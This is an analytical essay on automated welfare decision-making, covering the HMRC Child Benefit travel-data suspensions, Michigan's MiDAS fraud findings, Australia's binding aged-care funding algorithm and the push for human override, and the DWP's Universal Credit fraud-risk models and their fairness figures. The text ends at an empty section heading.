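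In June 2020, the Court of Appeal decided the *Johnson* case on different grounds. It held that the DWP had read the regulations correctly, but that the minister's refusal to make an exception for this group was irrational, and so unlawful. English courts seldom find a policy irrational, but here the problem was predictable and easy to describe, the claimants had done nothing to cause it, and the sums mattered to people on low incomes. The DWP argued that exceptions would undermine a system designed to run automatically, but the court did not accept this as a sufficient reason.

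The ruling was narrow. In 2021 the same court rejected a challenge by a woman whose employer paid her every four weeks, holding that it was lawful to test her pay against a monthly earnings threshold. Four weeks' pay fell below that threshold, so the benefit cap limited her award in most months, although she worked enough hours to be exempt if her employer had paid her monthly.

### Flights out with no flight home

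Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million British families. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, may have no contact with a claimant between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so a family that emigrates without telling HMRC can keep receiving payments for years. To find such families, HMRC asked the Home Office to compare HMRC's list of claimants with airline data and return the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened next.

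A recorded flight out with no recorded flight back was meant to suggest that someone had emigrated. The Home Office had warned that the data couldn't establish where someone lived. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records include people who never boarded. The records covered only flights, so they missed anyone who came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel. People from Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, fly back to Dublin and cross the land border with no record of their return. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a family who booked a holiday in Portugal in 2023, cancelled it because of a serious illness, and received a letter from HMRC about the trip two years later.

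In a 2024 pilot, experienced compliance officers checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) tax records for signs that claimants were still working in Britain. This took judgement, because an occupational pension can look like wages, and a company director may be on a British payroll while living elsewhere. The officers removed 527 of 4,183 matches in this way before HMRC contacted anyone.

When HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025, these officers were not available, and it used temporary staff instead. It decided that the check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Operational and policy staff had agreed the change at a workshop in May, without a formal risk assessment. HMRC also failed to notice that the Home Office was now searching five years of travel records instead of one.

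HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and then asked the family for evidence. Anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. At the peak, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in a week. It told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, since staff made each decision to suspend. But those staff no longer had to check the tax records most likely to show that a match was wrong.

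HMRC learned of the problem in October from a rise in phone calls, from MPs, and from newspaper reports. Total complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, so HMRC would have missed the problem if it had watched only that figure. At the end of the month it stopped opening enquiries and began a simpler PAYE check on the suspended claims, which restored 5,327 payments. BBC News' *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* reported criticism from MPs and an apology from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks.

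HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, but the number of eligible families has changed several times. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that 17,048 claimants had their payments back by the end of December. HMRC later found recording errors. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter to Parliament, it had included cases that it had assessed but never opened. A further letter to the Treasury Committee, by Marks (2026), revises the December count and gives the latest one:

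| Date and source | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, first count (Civil Service World) | 17,048 | not given | not given |
| December 2025, revised (Marks) | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| April 2026 (National Audit Office) | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 (Marks) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

About 61% of the people whose cases HMRC has closed were therefore eligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 out of 826 (90%) were eligible. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants, but this seems to leave out the 5,327 whose payments were restored after the PAYE check.

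Even the latest count of ineligible claimants may be wrong in both directions. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which probably allowed some who didn't qualify to keep their payments. It also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible. The count has fallen by about 300 since March, as people have asked HMRC to reconsider.

The missing check explains only part of the harm. If HMRC had run its simpler version of the check from the start, it would have spared 5,327 families, but at least 8,829 other eligible families would still have lost payments temporarily. Even in the pilot, which used experienced officers and the full check, HMRC suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families. HMRC could have avoided most of this harm by asking for evidence before it stopped payments, as it has done since March 2026.

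The travel data worked well for choosing which claimants to question. The pilot began with 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and HMRC judged 2,245 of those flagged to be ineligible. That is about 1% of the sample but 54% of the matches investigated, so random selection would have been far less efficient. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

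In the relaunched exercise, almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July were ineligible. That share may rise, because ineligible cases take longer to settle. In the first rollout, their share of closed cases rose from 8% in December to 39% by the following July.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

HMRC asked families for evidence before deciding they were ineligible. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency went further in October 2013, when it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which let it find claimants guilty of fraud without an officer looking at the file.

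MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, usually through an online account, with ten days to answer. Certain answers, or failing to reply, led to a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand the benefit back with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

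The first assumption, like Robodebt's, was that people earned their wages evenly, though over a shorter period. Michigan employers reported wages by quarter, and the software could divide them equally among the weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefit would appear to have earned about $460 in every week of the claim. The second assumption was that anyone who gave no explanation had lied on purpose, but many of the people accused had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked their accounts.

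The agency later re-examined its findings from October 2013 to August 2015, when it stopped making them automatically:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from the agency's earlier review of about 22,000 automatic findings. The agency produced these figures itself, though it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. The comparison suggests that staff prevented some false findings but doesn't prove it, since the cases they handled may have been different to begin with. A 44% error rate is far too high for accusations of fraud, and the staff's work in those cases fell well short of a proper investigation.

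Claimants found out when the agency demanded money or seized a tax refund. Appeals and lawsuits exposed the pattern, and the state's auditor general criticised the system in 2016. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. That October, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

### Was the software to blame?

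In three of the four cases, most of the records were accurate. The Australian tax office had the right annual incomes, British employers reported the right paydays, and Michigan's quarterly wages could be correct to the cent. The mistake was assigning the money to the wrong fortnight, month or week, so cleaning the data would not have helped. HMRC's travel records did contain errors, but even an accurate record of a flight to Spain can't show that the passenger came home by ferry.

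A defender of automation could reply that people had made all the important mistakes. *Johnson* supports this most clearly, because the Court of Appeal found that the software was applying the regulations as written. Robodebt would have been just as unlawful if clerks had averaged incomes by hand. People also decided to treat silence as proof of fraud in Michigan, and to stop families' payments in Britain before asking them anything. *The Automated Welfare State* similarly argues that automation as such was not the problem, and that earlier software had protected Australian benefit decisions from some serious errors while the agency was losing skilled staff.

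This reply is largely right about where the faults began, but automation also increased their scale. Before Robodebt, Australian compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt raised unlawful debts against an average of roughly 90,000 people a year, which would have been hard if an officer had needed to examine each case. The savings came partly from removing the conversation in which a claimant could have explained the mismatch.

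The apportionment error shows that a bad rule can do widespread damage without Robodebt's kind of automation, and that officers can apply a rule for 17 years without their agency recognising that it is unlawful. Officers are better placed to notice that a rule gets a particular person's circumstances wrong than to notice that the rule is unlawful, and they can act on what they notice only if they have the power to depart from the result.

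In response to *Johnson*, the government gave DWP officials some of that power. Since November 2020, regulations have allowed them to treat one of two monthly salaries as if it belonged to a different assessment period.

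## What happens when officers are not allowed to override the result?

Britain responded to *Johnson* by giving officials some freedom to depart from the software's result. Australia's Support at Home programme, launched in November 2025, gives assessors no such freedom. It pays for nursing, cleaning, meals and other help so that older people can stay out of residential care. An assessor interviews each applicant, but an algorithm sets the funding level, and the assessor has to accept it even if it looks wrong.

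### From an interview to a budget

During the interview, the assessor fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about the applicant's physical, cognitive and social needs. It contains 11 established clinical tests, and the assessor uses the ones that apply. The algorithm then uses the answers to place the applicant in one of eight funding levels, direct them to a more basic programme, or class them as ineligible for continuing help at home. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts the lowest level at A$10,731 a year and the highest at A$78,106. An error of one level changes the funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

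Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the funding algorithm. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their current help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone's care more complicated than that of others with the same abilities and help.

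Suppose two widowers both struggle to wash and cook. One has a daughter next door who helps him with both, and the other has nobody, so the second layer distinguishes between them. A third man also has nobody, but a further condition makes it harder to wash him safely, and the third layer is meant to capture that difference.

The Aged Care Rules 2025, which have legal force, spell out the first two layers. The third is a set of regression equations that estimate a person's needs from a weighted combination of answers, but the Rules do not give these equations.

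Ideally, the designers would have assessed many people, observed how much care each needed, and checked whether that care produced good results. The Hindustan Times article found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts looked at assessments and estimated how much support each person would need. If the algorithm was built this way, it reproduces judgements that experts made from written answers, without meeting the applicants.

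The article also argues that errors in the 11 clinical tests compound. If each test were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, the chance that all 11 were right would be

$$0.95^{11} \approx 0.57$$

But an assessor rarely needs all 11, a small mistake may leave the funding level unchanged, and mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. The calculation is a good reason to test the final funding levels, but it can't show how many of them are wrong.

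### How assessors lost the override

An assessment delegate legally makes the decision. This official approves access to services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act 2024 and sets the funding level under section 78. The delegate must follow the criteria in section 81-10 of the Rules, which the department interprets as ruling out any continuing home-care level except the one the IAT produces. The delegate is therefore legally responsible for a funding level she cannot change.

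The department put this interpretation into version 8.1 of its assessment manual, which applied from 1 November 2025. Assessors can still depart from the IAT's result to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care at home, but they must not use an override to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4. The software kept its override function, which asks for a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers. Its prepared answers for staff said that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people either, but should consider culturally appropriate tests within the IAT.

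HelloCare (2026), a trade publication, says that assessors had expected to exercise clinical judgement over the result, and that the government removed this power without consultation or announcement. However, the released documents include a script for phoning every assessment organisation the day before the change, though the wider public heard much less. According to Aged Care Guide, evidence at Senate estimates (hearings where senators question officials) showed that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before it removed the override. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the IAT, has said she felt "fury" at what the government had turned it into.

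An earlier plan was more cautious. In April 2023 the department began a three-month trial that collected 22,002 assessments, and it asked Taylor Fry, an actuarial consultancy, whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly setting anyone's funding. It advised running such a system for a while before using it to determine funding. An important consideration in its review was that a person might still make the final decision, and it did not examine whether the system would be good enough to decide alone.

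The department later cited the same 22,000 assessments in an answer it prepared for assessors who asked how it knew that the algorithm would get the level right. They are not enough to show that it would. Fewer than 3% of the people in the trial took the tests for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence or depression, which is fewer than about 660 people per test. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most people did not meet the criteria for taking them. Even if that is right, the trial would contain few people with any one of these problems and fewer still with an unusual combination. Assessors also very rarely used the tests for cognitive impairment until the department reminded them, halfway through the trial, how important those tests were.

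### Whose needs might it underestimate?

A correct set of answers may still lead to the wrong level, for example when someone has motor neurone disease. The disease progressively destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, so a person who can walk and feed themselves at the interview may be able to do neither a few months later. An assessor who knows the disease would plan for this. A questionnaire about present abilities could understate how much help the person will soon need, unless the third layer of the algorithm allows enough for rapid decline.

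*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement by the motor neurone disease charity MND Australia, refers to hundreds of complaints and concerns about the IAT from assessors, families and advocates. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a similar complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her extensive needs. The complaint is about her priority, so a higher funding level alone would not have solved her problem. The Hindustan Times article says that the algorithm may also underestimate cognitive, safety and complex care needs.

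None of these sources gives an error rate for people with motor neurone disease or any other group. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) says that several features of the programme, including the IAT and user charges, too often hasten people's decline and their entry into hospital or residential care. This is an expert watchdog's judgement of the whole programme and doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect.

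*Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by the opposition politician David Batt, reports that officials told the Senate of 989 requests for review in the new programme's first five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The monthly average rose from about 14 to about 198. The department says that assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If that pace continued, a little over 1% of applicants requested a review in those five months. Unhappiness with the new programme, publicity and the loss of the override could all have contributed to the increase.

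Aged Care Guide gives the outcome of 541 requests:

| Outcome of the request | Number |
|---|---|
| Original decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions that they either upheld or altered. This is a high proportion, but people who ask for a review probably have stronger cases than those who don't. The figures also don't separate mistakes in the answers from faults in the algorithm. If someone gets a higher level because the reviewer corrected an answer about her mobility, the first assessment was wrong, but the algorithm may have worked as its designers intended.

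### The Ombudsman and the Senate

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report on 26 October 2026. It was far more critical than his office had been in 2017, when it wrongly cleared Robodebt. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably. He agreed that the current law gives assessors no power to replace the result, but thought it should change. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he wrote that the department had failed to understand important parts of its own legal framework and might still not understand them.

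Several of his findings concern what the department told the public. It had said it tested the IAT and consulted people about it, but the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This helps to explain a dispute at the Senate hearings, where critics learned that the algorithm had never had a trial, while the department cited 22,000 trial assessments. Assessors tried out the questions in 2023, but they did not trial the binding system that began in 2025. The department also said it had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to improve the algorithm. A sample that large should contain many more unusual cases, but it can show whether people got the right level only if someone also found out what care they needed.

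Anderson said that without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. Both statements can be true, because regression equations are easier to inspect than many machine learning models, but outsiders need access to them first. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson thought it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

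He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to provide plain-language explanations, a route to review, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to set up a body to monitor and audit such decisions. SocialMag adds that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

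The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that Anderson said many results were inappropriate, but this can't be a measured rate. The strongest evidence in the report is about law, transparency and supervision, and it would justify changing the system even if most people were on the right level.

The main one of his ten recommendations is a law allowing assessment delegates to substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this proposal without agreeing to it, and pointed to a narrower procedure for referring complex cases. His other recommendations include a thorough review of the legislation and of the rules behind the algorithm, clearer explanations of how to seek a review, and stronger audits.

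In November a Senate committee published an interim report on Support at Home. It made 19 recommendations, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story. One was to change the law immediately so that clinicians could override the algorithms during an assessment. Senators argued that the algorithms often underestimate need. Labor members of the committee held back their views until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

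### Is a binding result fairer?

The department argues mainly that the algorithm is consistent, giving people with similar characteristics and needs the same funding. If assessors could change the level, a person's funding would depend partly on which assessor came to the house. A family that argued well might get more than a woman living alone who didn't like to make a fuss. Assessors would probably raise levels more often than they lowered them, since few people complain about getting too much, and each increase would leave less for those still waiting. This concern is reasonable, given the wide disparities between US disability judges.

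A binding result ensures that two people with identical answers get the same level, but two assessors may still record different answers about the same person. One may accept a proud man's claim that he can shower alone, while another asks when he last did so. This makes the quality of assessors more important. Yet UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian article, reports that the department did not enforce the quality checks in its contracts or verify that all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed.

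An assessor who can't change the level may also be tempted to adjust the answers until the algorithm produces the level she wants. How often Australian assessors do this is unknown. Adjusting the answers would be worse than an open override, because the record would contain false information and no sign that anyone had disagreed with the result. An assessor who overrides the result has to give a reason, and the department can look for assessors or regions that override unusually often.

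Treating people alike on the basis of the form is fair only if the form includes everything that should affect their funding. Suppose two women give the same answers, but one lives alone at the end of a dirt road where carers can seldom reach her, and the algorithm does not account for this. Giving both the same level of funding would be consistent, but it would not treat them equally in any useful sense.

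The department can reply that many wrong levels come from wrong answers, and that correcting the answer is better than overriding the result. This is true when an answer is wrong, because the correction leaves an accurate record. A delegate has 42 days from the decision to request a correction. But correction does not help someone whose answers are all accurate and whose level is still too low.

Cost control is also a legitimate aim, although recent spending makes it a less pressing reason to prohibit every override. If assessors moved 5% of the roughly 390,000 people with continuing packages up by one level, at A$5,300 to A$20,000 each, it would cost between about A$103 million and A$390 million a year. HeadTopics reports an MP's statement that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year, even though more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved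 level of help at the end of June. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed a shortage of provider capacity. An underspend in one year doesn't show that the programme could afford generous overrides indefinitely. If providers lack staff, a higher level also may not bring more care. But a government could control the cost by limiting or auditing overrides without forbidding them.

The evidence therefore supports the department's concern about uneven assessments, but it doesn't show that a binding result leads to more equal treatment. The department could test this by sending two assessors separately to the same applicants and comparing the resulting levels. This test would not show whether overrides would make the levels more accurate.

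### Referral is not an override

In mid-2026 the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore the override. Andrew Wallace MP's *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments* records that the Greens, One Nation and independent senator David Pocock supported it, and Labor opposed it. Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives, so the bill can't become law without the government's agreement. Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reports that Rae promised a different form of human oversight.

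UA.News says that in July the government announced a procedure for assessors to refer erroneous results to the department. On 16 October the government announced a stronger form of review for some decisions, and it expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the algorithms set funding and priority, which should report in the first half of 2027.

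None of these measures lets the assessor or delegate override the result. Suppose a woman's answers put her on level 3, but the assessor is confident that she needs level 4. An override would let the delegate approve level 4 straight away and record why, whereas a referral leaves her on level 3 until somebody who may never have met her agrees to the change. She may also fail to qualify for the new route, because needing slightly more help than a formula predicts is not exceptional. The Ombudsman's test of whether the result is clinically inappropriate would cover her even if her circumstances were not rare.

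Applicants can already ask the department to reconsider a decision if they apply in writing within 28 days of receiving it. That right is valuable, but it leaves the older person to challenge the decision, and they may be ill and may not know how the algorithm reached its result. A new assessment can be slow. The Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals.

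It is also unclear how much freedom a reviewer would have. If the Rules permit only the level that the algorithm produces, a departmental reviewer who accepts all the answers cannot legally set a different level, just as the delegate cannot. Unless the law gives reviewers that power, the new route can help only people whose answers were wrong.

Referral does have one advantage, because a central team that saw disputed cases from across the country could treat them consistently and notice, for example, that they kept involving people with motor neurone disease. Anderson welcomed the October announcement but still wanted the law changed. A government could provide both an override and a central team that studies how assessors use it.

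### Arkansas tried this first

A decade earlier, Arkansas had taken a similar decision away from nurses. One of its Medicaid programmes gave disabled and older people a set number of hours each week with a paid carer, who helped them get out of bed, wash and eat. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used her own judgement to set the hours. In January 2016, the state began to use an algorithm instead. The nurse still visited and asked the questions, but the algorithm used about 60 of the answers to put each person into one of 23 groups, which determined their hours.

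Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who needed help with most physical tasks, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her understood what the cut would mean for her but had no power to change it. Legal Aid of Arkansas began hearing from many others whose hours had fallen although their health had not improved.

The lawsuits uncovered errors in the software. The company that installed the algorithm had used a version that did not account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Some assessment answers were also misleading. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the foot was missing.

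If nurses had been able to override the result, they could have protected many of these people while the errors remained in the software. Overrides might not have exposed the errors, because each nurse saw only her own clients and the state could have attributed a large number of overrides to soft-hearted nurses. Lawyers found the errors because they could compare clients, obtain the algorithm and question the people responsible for it under oath.

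The courts decided the cases on procedure. A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's notices had not properly explained the cuts. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order protecting a group of recipients from the algorithm while their case continued. In 2018 the trial judge invalidated the rule that introduced the algorithm, because the state had not properly told the public that it would replace the nurses' discretion. Arkansas introduced a new assessment system in 2019, in which nurses work out the hours using standard times for each task.

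The courts did not find that nurses were more accurate than a correctly coded algorithm, and they did not establish a general right to an override. No investigation has reported coding errors in Australia like those in Arkansas, although outsiders have had little opportunity to look for them. Australia also wrote much of its algorithm into the Rules, so a challenge like the one that succeeded in Arkansas would probably be harder there.

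### Budgets for disabled people

Australia may extend binding results to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, most of whom are younger than people who use aged care. Algorithms have helped to set NDIS budgets for years. The 2023 iTnews article *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"* explains that software generated a "typical support package" from a person's age, disability and level of function. Officials could alter the package if it did not meet the person's needs, and a delegate had to approve the final plan, so the software supported the decision but did not bind officials.

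A previous government had wanted to go further by sorting people into 400 "personas", each with its own budget. Disabled people and their organisations objected that even 400 types could not capture the variety of their needs, and the government abandoned the plan in July 2021. Bill Shorten, the minister at the time of the article, promised to keep using automation without giving up manual planning.

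Parliament changed the law in 2024 so that, for a new type of plan, an assessor will examine the person's support needs and the National Disability Insurance Agency will then calculate a total budget by a method set out in a legal instrument. How far officials can depart from the calculated budget depends on what the method allows. Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that agency staff would have no discretion to amend a computer-generated plan, and that the appeals tribunal would be able to order a new assessment but not to set a different budget itself.

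If the government adopts that arrangement, NDIS officials will be in much the same position as aged-care delegates, and appeals will be weaker than they were. We don't yet know whether officials will be able to depart from the calculated result, or how well the calculated budgets will match what people need. Matching budgets to needs is especially difficult in the NDIS because participants' disabilities vary so widely, which was the objection that defeated the 400 personas.

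## What do fraud risk scores do to claimants and to the officers who receive them?

Fraud scores usually leave officers much more freedom than Australia's home-care algorithm does. An officer who receives a flagged claim can approve it, refuse it or ask for more evidence, whatever the score. But the agency may have stopped the claimant's payments before the officer opens the file, and she may already expect to find fraud.

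### From past cases to a flag

To build a score, developers collect past claims and label each one by its outcome, such as "refused as fraudulent" or "paid". They then train a model to find combinations of facts that were more common among the refused claims. For each new claim, the model estimates the probability of fraud as a number between 0 and 1.

The agency still has to choose a threshold score for flagging claims. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims a month, has enough staff to review 500, and finds that 500 score above 0.30. If it sets the threshold at 0.30, claims scoring 0.31 and 0.95 get the same flag, while a claim scoring 0.29 gets none. If the scores are accurate, 69 out of 100 claims that score 0.31 are not fraudulent. A lower threshold would catch more fraud, but because fraud is rare, most of the extra flags would be false.

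The agency also decides what to show the officer. If she sees only a flag, she knows to check the claim but not what to look for. With a score, she can tell a marginal case from an extreme one. Reasons, such as "same bank account as three other claims", let her check a specific point quickly, though she may then check nothing else.

### The Universal Credit advances model

New Universal Credit claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment, but they can ask for a repayable advance in the meantime. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the official who then ran the DWP, cites around 100,000 fraudulent requests worth £100 million to £150 million over 18 months in the scheme's early days.

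The DWP has scored requests with a machine learning model since May 2022. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a request that scores above the threshold goes to a caseworker, and the DWP pays nothing until she has reviewed it. The DWP doesn't show her the score or tell her that the model chose the request. It also sends her some low-risk requests so that she can't assume every file is suspicious.

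These precautions are sensible, but their effect depends on the share of referrals that are low-risk. If only one in 50 were, an experienced caseworker would soon learn to assume that any referral was high-risk. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the British government's public register of algorithms, does not give the number of referrals, on the ground that publishing it could help criminals. Hiding the score also leaves the caseworker with no stated reasons for the referral to check, so she has to review the whole request.

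The main published evidence that the model works is a ratio. A fairness assessment, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample, which combined random high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This can't mean half of each. If caseworkers refuse a share $r$ of high-risk requests and a share $q$ of low-risk ones, the model's advantage over a half-and-half sample would be

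$$\frac{r}{(r+q)/2} = \frac{2r}{r+q} \leq 2$$

The DWP presumably sampled both groups at the same rate, which would make the control group resemble an ordinary random sample. But the ratio of 2.9 doesn't show how many flags are right. Caseworkers would refuse 2.9% of flagged requests if they would refuse 1% of random ones, and 29% if they would refuse 10%.

The DWP also counts a referral as correct whenever a caseworker refuses payment. If a caseworker refused an honest person because they couldn't produce a document in time, that person would count as a correctly identified fraudster. The DWP updates the model using review outcomes, so mistakes like this could also affect later scores.

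### Whom does it flag?

The fairness assessment compares groups in two ways. It asks how likely the model was to refer each group's requests, and how likely a caseworker was to refuse a request once the model had referred it. Multiplying the two gives a third figure, which shows how often a request from the group ended in a refusal after a referral. In every column, 1 means the same rate as the comparison group:

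| Group (comparison group) | Referral | Referral correct | Referred and refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| People who reported an illness (others) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

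Claimants aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely as the comparison group to be referred, but they made only 0.1% of the requests. They are also unusual, because people of that age can get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after a transfer from an older benefit.

The DWP treats a result as good if the first two figures are both above 1 or both below 1. On this test, it accepted that the model worked less well than it should for older claimants and non-UK nationals, and promised to retrain the model. But the test is too lenient. Couples passed because both their figures are below 1, even though the model referred them nearly as often as single people and those referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct. The DWP did recognise a problem with the results for people aged 55 to 65, although the gap was smaller, with their referrals 58% as likely to be correct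 as those of their comparison group.

The model's flags were about as likely to be right for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, which is one reasonable definition of fairness. But because the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, it also delayed their legitimate requests more than twice as often. An agency can make flags equally reliable for both groups or give honest people in both groups the same chance of a false flag, but it generally can't do both if the groups' recorded fraud rates differ.

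IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) describes an inquiry by the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain. The DWP showed it confidential evidence that nationality was not a risk factor in the model, and the watchdog took no further action. However, a model that doesn't use nationality can still flag non-UK nationals more often, for instance if they tend to have shorter records in Britain.

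The DWP could not test for disparities by race, disability or most other legally protected characteristics because too few claimants had answered its optional equality questions. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis had found disparities related to disability. In the 2025 figures, people who reported an illness were less likely to be referred, although reporting an illness is not the same as meeting the legal definition of disability.

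### Was it worth it?

The National Audit Office puts the model's savings at £4.4 million from 2022–23 to 2024–25. Caseworkers refused around 7,000 of the requests it flagged, according to Schofield. The savings come to about £630 per refused request and £1.5 million a year, in a scheme that paid out £0.8 billion in 2024–25. The DWP can't separate the model's cost from its other spending on data analysis, so nobody can tell whether it has paid for itself. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, who questioned whether the tool was proportionate to its results.

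The DWP replies that the model is one of several controls that have together greatly reduced fraud, and that it helped to more than halve the problem. Schofield gives estimates of £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap, and the DWP infers both from wider fraud statistics because it doesn't regularly measure the fraud rate in a random sample of advances. Fraud may well have fallen substantially, and the prospect of a check may have deterred some people, but the figures don't show how much of any fall the model caused. The DWP sent MPs a further assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026.

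### Targeted Case Reviews and the 21% figure

In November 2026 it emerged that the DWP was testing another machine learning model, this time to choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that staff will still make every decision about a claim. The DWP will keep some selection criteria secret, and says it would consider alternatives if the model performed badly.

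The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at the University of York, objected that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. The figure matches DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), which records mistakes in 243,600 of 1,149,940 reviews from 2022–23 to 2024–25. But it doesn't measure the new model's performance. The National Audit Office explains that DWP chose some of those claims at random and the others with simple rules, which look for circumstances or behaviour that suggest a higher risk of error.

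The 21% includes honest mistakes and people whom the DWP had paid too little, so it is not a fraud rate, and some of the people it counts gained from their review. The rate fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third, as the number of reviews rose from about 24,000 to 924,000. The DWP had expected 24% in the third year.

Whether 21% is low depends on what random selection would find. The DWP found that 24% of a random sample of claims were incorrect for its 2024–25 fraud and error statistics, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the statistics count any mistake of 10p or more, whereas Targeted Case Reviews look for larger sums. According to the DWP's equality analysis, targeting raises the share of reviewed claims found to have errors by around 12 percentage points. If this compares rule-selected and randomly selected claims within the programme, it's the better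 test, because the same staff applied the same standard to both. The new model would need to outperform the existing rules in the same kind of comparison.

The programme also has a stronger financial case than the advances model. It cost about £358 million up to March 2025 and saved an estimated £581 million over the same period. The DWP expects to save about as much again in later years from the overpayments those reviews stopped, though that figure depends on its estimate of how long each mistake would have continued.

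### What a flag does before anyone decides

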